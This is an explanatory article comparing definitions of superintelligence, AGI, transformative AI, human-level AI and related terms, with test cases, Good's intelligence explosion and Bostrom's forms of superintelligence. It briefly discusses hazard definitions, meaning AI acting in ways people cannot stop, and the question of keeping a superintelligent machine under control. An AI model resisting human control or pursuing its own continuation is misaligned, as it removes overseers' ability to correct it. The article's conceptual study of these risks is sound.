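# Superintelligence, AGI, transformative AI and powerful AI: the names for the AI systems people worry about

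## Four ways to define the AI systems people worry about

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have many names for the systems that concern them. The best known are superintelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI), transformative AI and powerful AI, but there are also several narrower terms. Philosophers coined some of these names, and executives, grantmakers and government officials coined others for their own purposes. People use the names interchangeably in conversation, but the definitions differ, and a system can meet one without meeting another.

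Two people can agree on every fact about the future of AI and still disagree about when AGI will arrive, because they define it differently. Suppose both expect that in 2030 some company will have a system able to do nearly all office work, that other firms will take years to adopt it, and that the first clear effect on employment will come in 2045. If one defines AGI by what a system can do and the other by its effect on employment, the first will date its arrival to 2030 and the second to 2045. No experiment could settle their dispute, because they would predict the same results. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give nearly this example, with a researcher and an economist, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the American research organisation RAND, and point out that both may be right.

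They separate three moments that people tend to conflate when they use the word "AGI". First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, firms build it into products and daily work. Later still, its effects become measurable in productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps can be long. American manufacturing as a whole, for example, became more productive only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

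Agreeing on definitions removes only one source of dispute. Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition.

### The four kinds of definition

Most definitions identify these AI systems by one of four things: what they can do, what they cause, what makes them dangerous, or something an official can measure.

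An ability definition lists what a system can do, usually in comparison with humans. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quotes the best-known example, from the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Which systems qualify depends heavily on the details of the comparison. The humans may be typical workers or the best specialists alive, the tasks may be most paid work or everything a mind can do, and the machine may or may not have to match people on price.

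Two surveys of AI researchers asked about "high-level machine intelligence" but defined it differently. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quotes one definition, a machine that can do most people's jobs "at least as well as a typical human." *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes the other, in which unaided machines "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The second definition is much harder to meet. Such differences in wording are easy to lose track of. A report by Sarma and colleagues, which is partly about this sort of confusion, at one point attributes the first definition to a later round of the second survey.

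Breadth of ability is also separate from level of ability. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Two people can classify the same chatbot differently if one takes "AGI" to mean "general" and the other takes it to mean "as clever as us".

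An effect definition classifies an AI system by what it causes in the world, whatever its abilities. The standard example is Karnofsky's "transformative AI", which means AI that sets off a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A term based on impact suited Open Philanthropy, which judged causes partly by how many people they affect and how deeply. It also let Karnofsky set aside debates about whether machines might be conscious. Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

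Effect definitions are also hard to apply to a new model. Laboratory tests can't establish how much it will change the world, because that depends on who uses it, for what, and how everyone else responds. An effect definition can help a grantmaker decide what deserves attention, but it is much less useful to someone deciding whether to release a model.

A hazard definition names the properties that would make a system dangerous, such as an ability to act in ways people could not stop. Critch and Krueger gave the main argument for this approach, which is that AI could conceivably cause human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. If they are right, anyone who waits for AGI before taking precautions may wait too long.

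AI companies already use hazard thresholds on a small scale. Fried (2026), in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI had placed its new model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI limited access to the model's strongest cyber capabilities. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether this model qualified. The narrow question of hazard was easier to act on than the broad question of ability. However, a hazard definition assumes a theory of danger, so the term is of little use to readers who reject that theory.

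The fourth kind of definition is meant to give laws a threshold that inspectors can check. It is usually based on training compute, the total amount of computation used to make a model. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that officials can observe inputs more easily than abilities, but they call such thresholds crude. The same amount of computation can produce models of different ability, companies can aim to stay just under the threshold, and the relevant figures are often trade secrets.

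Some legal definitions have no threshold. In September 2026, the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) told US federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which is the US Code's existing definition of AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A program that recommends films would seem to meet this definition.

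Few terms fit only one kind of definition. For example, one way for a system to meet Karnofsky's second, more detailed definition of transformative AI is to have the ability to do most of the world's jobs. Different purposes also call for different kinds of definition. Sarma and colleagues would base safety and security measures on what systems can do, because a dangerous ability can matter long before it is widely used, whereas labour and education policy can follow economic effects. They cite war games from 2024 in which the players' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI, and also varied with how much time they thought they had.

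### Timelines, existential risk and frontier labs

An AI timeline is a forecast of when a named kind of AI will exist. People often give it as a single number, as in "a five-year timeline", but that number summarizes a spread of probabilities over many years. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* describes several ways to turn the spread into a number, which can give very different results.

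A forecaster might give AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving in 2028, 20 percent in 2035, 20 percent in 2060 and 20 percent never. The most likely single year is 2028. The median, the first year by which AGI is more likely than not to have arrived, is 2035. The mean is about 2038 if it covers only the futures in which AGI arrives. Over all the futures, it is infinite or undefined, because "never" has no date. Most people probably mean the median, which forecasting sites such as Metaculus use. Still, anyone who hears "my AGI timeline is ten years" could ask both what the speaker means by AGI and whether ten years is the median or one of the other figures.

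Existential risk has a narrow sense and a wide one. Critch and Krueger use the term to mean the risk of human extinction. They focus on extinction rather than the broader class of global catastrophes because it is relatively concrete and people broadly agree that survival matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the term into general use, also counts events that humanity would survive but that would permanently and drastically limit its potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny, for example, would be an existential catastrophe only in Bostrom's sense.

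A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general models of its day. The usual examples in 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People call them labs out of habit, although they are businesses with products and customers. The frontier moves whenever one of them releases a more capable model.

### The terms by date

The years below mark either the first known use of a term or the text that gave it its present meaning. Strong AI, in the philosopher John Searle's sense, falls outside the four kinds because it means a machine that is itself a conscious mind. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* explains that this is separate from how well the machine performs tasks.

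| Year | Term | Who | Kind of definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | I. J. Good, mathematician | Ability |
| 1980 | Strong AI | John Searle, philosopher | A claim about minds |
| 1997 | Artificial general intelligence | Mark Gubrud, in a paper on nanotechnology and security | Ability |
| 1998 | Superintelligence | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Ability |
| 2005 | Human-level AI (the phrase is older) | Nils Nilsson, computer scientist | Ability |
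| 2014 | High-level machine intelligence | Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in a survey | Ability |
| 2016 | Transformative AI | Karnofsky | Effect |
| 2018 | AGI, in OpenAI's charter | OpenAI | Ability, measured by paid work |
| 2020 | Prepotent AI | Critch and Krueger | Hazard, with an effect built in |
| 2021 | PASTA, a process for automating scientific and technological advancement | Holden Karnofsky | Ability |
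| 2021 | APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware) | Joe Carlsmith, philosopher | Hazard |
| 2023 | Frontier AI | Policy researchers and the UK government | Ability in policy papers, measurable features in law |
| 2024 | Powerful AI | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Ability |
| 2026 | Super Intelligence, for all AI | The White House | Legal, with no threshold |

### Five test cases

Applying each term to the same five cases makes the definitions easier to compare. Four of the cases are invented and the fifth is real. Each invented case separates properties that usually appear together in stories about AI, such as broad ability and great influence, or skill at research and having aims.

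1. The surveillance system. A government has a program that reads messages, payments and camera footage and picks out anyone who is beginning to organise against it. The program can do nothing else. It cannot hold a conversation or write software, and police officers, not machines, make the arrests. It works so well that the government rules unopposed for generations. Karnofsky raised a milder version in 2016, a leap in surveillance that comes from cutting the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data.

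2. The remote worker. This system can do any job that a person could do from home with a computer, as well as the median employee in that job and at the same cost. It matches the median accountant and the median programmer, and it is nowhere near the best of either. It does no physical work, so it cannot nurse a patient or mend a roof. How quickly employers would take it up is left open.

3. The costly scientist. In every field of science this system is the equal of the best living researcher. Each answer takes it a year and costs a billion dollars. A government that set aside twenty billion dollars could put twenty questions to it, and would presumably choose them with care. The case is there because some definitions mention cost or speed and others leave them out.

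4. The researcher without goals. Someone gives this system a question, and it does everything a human research team would do: it reads the literature, forms hypotheses, designs and runs the experiments, and reports what it found. It can work on any subject, including how to build better AI. Then it stops. It has no preference about what people do with the answer, does not try to keep itself running, and starts nothing that nobody has asked for.

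5. The best public models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra and its closest rivals prove famous theorems, yet they fall short on ordinary professional tasks. Sarma and colleagues use the word "jagged" for this pattern, exceptional ability in some domains beside weakness in others. The models are neither secret nor scarce. When OpenAI launched Astra it promised access within days to ChatGPT's paying subscribers, and it advertised both an improved result on the gaps between prime numbers and the drafting of a tax return.

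## Strong AI, human-level AI and AGI: three ideas often treated as one

"Strong AI", "human-level AI" and "AGI" are different ideas, though many people use the terms interchangeably. The philosopher John Searle defined "strong AI" when asking whether a program could have a mind. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson defined "human-level AI" when asking whether machines could do people's jobs. The researchers who coined "AGI" wanted a name for machines with broad rather than narrow ability.

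### Strong AI is a claim about programs and minds

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) contrasts two views of AI. On the "weak" view, computers are useful tools for studying the mind because they let researchers test hypotheses more rigorously. On the "strong" view, a computer running the right program literally understands things, and the program also explains how people understand them. Searle had no objection to the weak view but argued against the strong one.

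The program he chose as his example, written by Roger Schank's group at Yale, could do little more than answer questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, it could work out that he had not eaten the hamburger. Supporters of strong AI held that such a program understood the story. The word "strong" therefore described how much they claimed for the program rather than how much it could do.

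Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of writing in Chinese, a language he doesn't know, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in stories and questions. He follows the rules and passes out answers that nobody can tell from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of it. Since he does everything the computer does, he concluded that the computer understands nothing either.

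One common reply was that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about this argument, but their disagreement matters little for naming AI systems, because both sides grant that the room's answers are as good as a person's.

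Searle also accepted that machines can think. He regarded brains as machines, and thought that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think too. He denied only that running a program is enough for thinking.

### Human-level AI and the employment test

In 2005 Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with what he called the "employment test." To pass, AI programs must be able to do the work that people are normally paid to do. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The test includes physical work. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, which quotes the proposal, treats a challenge named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, making coffee in any randomly chosen home, as a special case of Nilsson's test.

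Later in the same article, Nilsson relaxed the requirement so that machines need only have the potential to automate the jobs, whether or not anyone uses them to do so. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, notes this change in a footnote. The relaxed test depends only on ability, so a country's ban on robot nurses, for example, would not stop AI from counting as human-level.

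The test doesn't require a machine to have an inner life or, strictly speaking, to be able to do more than one job. A thousand programs that can each do one job would raise the score as much as one program that could learn all thousand, even though Nilsson himself wanted researchers to build general-purpose systems that could learn jobs as people do.

### Two origins of "AGI"

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper written for a Foresight conference that warned about weapons. Gubrud applied the term to systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. These systems could replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, such as managing a mine or planning a battle. He added that they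 need not be "conscious".

In Gubrud's account, the danger comes from governments whose machines do exactly as they are told. He cared about machines replacing people because people limit the scale of war. They get tired, make mistakes, go home, and resist being forced into senseless conflicts. A fully automated military could be "ordered into action without delay or resistance." If two rivals could each build up arms quickly in this way, neither could safely let the other start first.

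The term later appeared again independently. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI". He thought that title was too controversial and emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Some accounts also credit the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss, whom Goertzel doesn't mention. The book came out in 2005, and Goertzel learned of the 1997 paper a few years later.

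The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel had in mind, but Goertzel had two objections to the term. Its opposite is "weak", which seemed a needless insult to existing systems such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess well. Philosophers also already used the term in Searle's sense. Goertzel describes that sense as the view that we should credit a system with a mind if it behaves as though it has one. But Searle was criticizing the view that the right program is enough for a mind, and a person could hold either view without the other.

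Goertzel liked "AGI" partly because it recalled the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But he had doubts about all three words. He thought that "artificial" suggests a mere tool, that no real system is totally general, and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is.

### A measure of generality that leaves people out

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to make "general" and "intelligence" exact. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal definition: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned it into a formula:

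$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $\pi$ is the agent, which is anything that picks its next action, possibly at random, on the basis of everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing keys.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The rewards define the agent's goal.
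- $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour, including any element of chance, a computer could in principle calculate, and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

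An agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards in all environments, each multiplied by that environment's weight. The weight halves with every extra bit of complexity, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth.

Nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments, so some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be marked wrong on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter took this as evidence that people already regard a preference for simplicity as part of intelligence.

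Deep Blue scores badly on this measure because it is superb only at chess, a fairly complex environment that carries little weight, and useless in every other environment. A crude learning program scores higher by recording which actions earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeating the best one. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score. The formula doesn't include human performance, whereas an IQ score compares a person with other people.

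The measure also doesn't test separately for understanding, which was Searle's concern. Legg and Hutter replied to the Chinese room argument that understanding matters to them only to the extent that it affects performance, and the score already reflects that. They took the same view of a machine that answers everything from an impossibly large look-up table. How it works doesn't matter to them if it performs well in a huge range of environments.

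Applying the measure to real systems is much harder. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that turning it into a practical test "is not straightforward". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights.

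Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, raises probably the most damaging problem. The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, and a suitable choice of computer can make any software agent come out optimal. Legg and Hutter had argued that switching computers changes this length, $K$, by at most a constant, which is small for reasonable machines. But $K$ is in an exponent, so a shift of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Deep Blue would presumably still score badly on any ordinary choice of computer, but deciding which choices are ordinary again requires human judgment.

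### How the three ideas merged

Goertzel's case against "strong AI" didn't persuade all his collaborators to drop the term. Legg, who had suggested "AGI" about nine years earlier, complained with Veness in 2011 that *strong* AI had no precise definition of intelligence. They went on to discuss "generally intelligent machines".

Other writers merged different pairs. In 2013 MIRI introduced Nilsson's test for "human-level AI", adding that this was "what I've been calling AGI". *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) uses "AGI" in its text, warning of machines "crossing the threshold of AGI". Reference works also treated AGI as human-level AI. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Wikipedia's July 2020 definition of AGI as the capacity to understand or learn "any intellectual task that a human being can." In July 2026 IBM still described AGI as replicating "human-level intelligence". Blaise Agüera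 y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean either superintelligence or something else, such as a machine having a soul or being conscious.

Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI vary mainly to suit the finances of those trying to build it, or the mystique of fringe ideologies. That may well be true of some company definitions, but it doesn't explain why a nonprofit or an encyclopedia would treat the three terms as one. A simpler explanation is that humans are the only familiar example of all three ideas. People have minds, do jobs and can work on almost any subject, so in everyday life nobody has to distinguish between these.

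### Two bad arguments that depend on the confusion

The merger makes it easy to argue that AI can't be dangerous because it can't be conscious:

1. The AI that people warn about is AGI, which is another name for strong AI.
2. Strong AI is a machine with a conscious mind.
3. No program can make a machine conscious.
4. So the AI that people warn about cannot exist.

"Strong AI" changes meaning between the first line and the second. The warnings are about what machines can do, so the first line is true only if "strong" means broadly capable. The second line relies on something like Searle's sense, which has nothing to do with capability. In his thought experiment, the lack of understanding did not make the answers any worse. If someone passed in a request for a battle plan, and the rules were good enough, the resulting plan would work as well as one written by a person who understood the request.

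A defender could coherently argue that some dangerous ability, such as long-range planning, requires consciousness, but that is a claim about performance and needs evidence. The Chinese room provides none, because Searle assumed that the performance was equal. A machine with no desires may be incapable of malice, but it could still be dangerous. Gubrud's arms race doesn't require malicious machines, and Deep Blue pursued checkmate without wanting to win. Consciousness still matters to whether people could wrong a machine, and perhaps to whether a machine could deserve blame.

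The other argument starts from a better premise:

1. Intelligence is a collection of different abilities and has no single scale.
2. So no point on the scale is the human level.
3. AGI means human-level AI, so AGI is not something anyone could build.
4. Nobody needs to fear a thing that nobody can build.

The opening claim is largely right, because there is no "human level" if the term means a point on a single scale. Yampolskiy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared human abilities to a landscape and advancing computers to a slow flood. The water covered arithmetic long ago and later reached chess, while hand-eye coordination stood on high ground.

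Nilsson's definition doesn't need one, however, because it only counts jobs. *Beyond the Turing Test* likewise sets aside whether AI can think and asks whether it can "hold down a job". The argument fails when it concludes that the machines are impossible because the phrase is vague. "Mountain" is a vague word too, since no exact height separates a mountain from a hill, but mountains still exist.

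The premise undermines the idea that AI will reach human level on a single day, but it is no reason to feel safe. Like Critch and Krueger, Yampolskiy holds that a dangerous AI doesn't have to be general; it only has to be better than humans in a few strategic domains. If abilities develop unevenly, a machine could reach that point while still very bad at ordinary work.

### Are humans general intelligences?

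Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave another reason to distinguish human-level AI from AGI. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Some possible agents could learn tasks that no human can, so by this definition humans are not general, and a machine that merely matched them would not be AGI.

One of his examples comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres connect each eye to the brain. LeCun says that if a surgeon cut them and reconnected them through a device that scrambled their order in a fixed way, the person could never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy. Yampolskiy adds tasks that narrow AI could already do in 2020, such as predicting from a picture of a retina whether someone smokes. He also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who notes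 that people are fairly good at finding the shortest route through a set of cities but bad at finding the longest.

These examples make the general point plausible but don't quite prove it. LeCun claims that vision would not reach "the same level of quality", whereas Yampolskiy's definition depends on whether an agent can learn the task at all. The argument also concerns people without computers. With a laptop, a researcher can predict smoking from retinal images, which is how researchers discovered it was possible.

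Yampolskiy then argues that if AGI can learn anything learnable, it is already superintelligent, so the debate over how fast AI would go from AGI to superintelligence "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions". That doesn't follow, because his definition only reserves the word "AGI" for systems that are already superintelligent, and getting from human-level AI to such a system could still take a week or a century. It is also doubtful that any real machine could meet his definition, given Goertzel's point that no real system is totally general.

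The usual reply is that "human-level" is only a convenient landmark. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", and the early AGI researchers expected machines to pass it. Although the point is arbitrary as a fact about minds, it matters for economies and armies because a machine that reaches it can replace a person. Gubrud didn't expect machines to stop there even briefly, because a machine that reproduced human intelligence would also have instant access to databases and never tire, and its owners could copy it without twenty years of schooling. He thought real systems would probably develop unusual mixes of abilities, "bypassing human equivalence".

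### The verdict on the five cases

Unlike the other definitions, Searle's term "strong AI" doesn't separate the five test cases, because it refers to a thesis about programs in general. Someone who accepts the thesis could say that any of the five had a mind if it ran the right program, while Searle would deny that running a program gave any of them a mind.

| Case | Human-level AI, by the employment test | AGI, by the 1997 definition | Universal intelligence |
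|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance system | No, it does one kind of job | No | Very low |
| Remote worker | Partly, since it does no physical work | Probably | Probably high |
| Costly scientist | No, except in research | No, it is too slow | Probably high, since cost doesn't count |
| Researcher without goals | Partly, in research jobs | Close, since it needs no aims of its own | Depends on how people use it |
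| Best public models of late 2026 | Partly | Not yet | Above any narrow system, but nobody can compute it |

An AI surveillance system could keep a government in power for generations without meeting the definitions of strong AI, human-level AI or AGI, so none of these definitions is a good way to judge how dangerous a system is.

The definitions differ most on the costly scientist. It takes a year to answer, so nobody could use it to run a factory or fly an aircraft, and it falls outside the 1997 definition despite its brilliance. Legg and Hutter count reward per step, regardless of how long a step takes or what it costs, so the system's slowness and expense don't lower its score on their measure.

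The researcher without goals is hard to assess with Legg and Hutter's measure, which scores agents by the reward they pursue, because this system pursues nothing unless asked. Left alone in an environment, it would score close to zero. If a person asked it at every step which action would bring the most reward, and then took that action, the person and the system together might score very high.

For the models of late 2026, Nilsson's fraction is more informative than a yes or no. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists results for GPT-6 Astra that range from 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, to 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. The listed test closest to Legg and Hutter's idea is ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the goal in unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and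 99.9 percent on one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

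## Superintelligence: what Good, Bostrom and later writers meant

Superintelligence means machines that far surpass people, while human-level AI and AGI usually mean machines that match them. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a superintelligent machine in 1965, decades before some companies made superintelligence their mission and campaigners tried to ban it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote the definition that most people now cite. Writers still disagree about how far a machine has to surpass people and whether it has to beat one person or thousands working together.

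### Good's definition already contains his argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." He concluded that it would set off an "intelligence explosion". The argument runs as follows, with the fourth line spelling out a step that Good left implicit:

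1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at designing machines.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it could design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine could design a better one still, and so on, until human intelligence was far behind.

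The word "all" in Good's definition covers AI research, so he didn't have to assume separately that the machine would be good at it. The capacity for self-improvement was therefore a consequence of his definition. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) instead makes that capacity part of what "ultraintelligence" means, and uses "superintelligence" for systems that may lack it.

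The fourth step is the doubtful one, because Good compared the machine with any one person, but teams design machines. Bostrom noted in the late 1990s that a new computer chip took about 400 engineers. A machine could be better than each of them without being better than all 400 together. A machine that can "far surpass" any one person might also surpass the team, or people might be able to run 400 copies of it, but the definition guarantees neither.

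The last step also depends on the redesigns coming quickly, which Good's definition does not guarantee. Suppose the first takes a year. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole series fits into two years, however many there are. If each takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements have already been made, ten redesigns take 1,023 years.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, cite some evidence for a slowdown. Keeping chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They doubt that this would hold back artificial researchers as much as human ones. Training a person takes years, but a company could run 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by taking its computers off other work, or within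 weeks by installing more. Experiments and chip factories would still take time, however many researchers there were.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Writers who quote this line often leave out the condition.

### Bostrom's definitions and his three forms

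In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998, first written in 1997), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and he counted social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity among them. His better-known definition, from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, requires the intellect to greatly outperform humans "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*).

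The later version compares the machine with "humans" rather than with the best human brains, which makes the standard less clear. Both versions are also weaker than Good's. A machine that excels in *virtually* all domains might not excel at designing machines, so the intelligence explosion he argued for no longer follows from the definition. This exception seems unlikely, since AI systems already speed up some AI research.

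Bostrom left open what a superintelligence is made of, mentioning digital computers, networks of computers and cultured brain tissue as possibilities. Good had thought designers would first need to understand more about the brain, human thought or both, and Bostrom also took imitating the brain seriously as a method. But a definition tied to one method would have excluded any machine that reached the same abilities another way, even though the consequences might be the same.

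He also left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. The paper was a forecast of when machines would outperform people, and he could make it without settling whether the machines would have experiences. Superintelligence is therefore separate from strong AI in Searle's sense, and someone who is sure that no program could ever be conscious can still expect a superintelligence.

*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that the book describes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.

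The notes illustrate the difference between speed and numbers with the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who worked at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, but ten people searching at once would find it only a bit faster than one. Bostrom thought such differences would matter less in the long run, because each form could eventually produce the others. A speed superintelligence, for example, could presumably spend a few thousand subjective years working out how to build a quality superintelligence.

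### Far above human, at what?

In some domains a machine can't be far better than humans, though these definitions assume that it can be in nearly every domain. No machine can reliably beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses, for example, because correct play always secures at least a draw. To allow for this, the AI theorist Yudkowsky's 2016 reference entry *Superintelligent* requires a superintelligence, in each cognitive domain, either to be better than all humans by a significant margin or to perform optimally.

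Other domains have no agreed measure. It isn't obvious what it would mean to far exceed humans in general wisdom, one of the items on Bostrom's list. Art raises the same difficulty because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, its value depends on audiences, critics and changing tastes. Still, there is plenty of room to outperform people in science, engineering and strategy. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a paper first written in 2016, found real limits to prediction but concluded that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence.

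A chess engine that beats every human is not a superintelligence under any of these definitions, because it can do nothing but play chess.

A large corporation is a harder case, because it can design an airliner, which no individual can do. In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, he said, they are not intellects and they do much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". If a collective superintelligence could be an intellect, it is difficult to see why a company could not, so the point about slowness is stronger. The reading group's notes give the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retailer. An employee may react at once, but the company as a whole did any thinking about it months or years earlier, when it worked out its procedures.

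Bostrom's later account excludes existing companies in another way. According to the reference entry *Collective superintelligence*, a group qualifies only if its overall performance vastly outstrips "that of any current cognitive system". An existing company is itself a current cognitive system, so it cannot meet this requirement.

A million copies of one expert, say a tax lawyer, could advise a million clients at once, but they would all make the same mistakes, and none of them would know more chemistry than the original. Greater numbers alone don't add breadth or guarantee good teamwork. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 2010 study in which groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. Their success had more to do with how well the members coordinated than with how intelligent the average or cleverest member was.

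The answer changes if the expert is a general system that can learn new fields. Its owners could then train some copies as chemists and others as engineers. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical AIs gains from working together. But they find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to superintelligence. That example combines the collective and speed forms, and much of the advantage may come from speed.

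### The objection that intelligence has no single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue that minds cannot all be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, although people often talk about machines "passing" the human level as if they could. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and the possible goals and environments vary enormously. To give intelligence a single score, someone would have to sort these goals and environments into types and decide how much each type counts. Equally plausible ways of doing this might give the same machine very different scores.

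They don't think human abilities are a neutral standard. People do well at tasks that suit their evolutionary history, but they can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

Bostrom's defenders can reply that a machine doesn't need a place on a single scale to beat people in every domain. Let $a_i$ be the machine's score in domain $i$, $h_i$ the best human score and $w_i$ the weight that someone gives to that domain. If $a_i > h_i$ in every domain, then

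$$\sum_i w_i a_i > \sum_i w_i h_i$$

for any positive weights. People could argue about the weights for ever and the machine would still come out ahead.

This works for "all domains" but less well for "virtually all". If a machine scores 9, 9, 9 and 2 in four domains and people score 5 in each, the machine wins by 29 to 20 when the domains have equal weight. But if the fourth domain counts ten times as much as each of the others, people win by 65 to 47. The number of domains is also a choice, since mathematics could count as one or as fifty. So the objection shows that some borderline cases will have no correct answer, but it doesn't apply to a machine that beats people at everything on anyone's list.

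Good's argument also survives, because it depends only on skill at designing machines. Claims about how fast intelligence will grow are more vulnerable because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe, intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it can be expressed as a single quantity.

They also predict that as long as AI works differently from the brain, it will combine superhuman abilities with odd gaps. They therefore think "savant" systems, a term from the philosopher Susan Schneider, are much more likely than general superintelligence. The AI models of 2026 fit that description so far.

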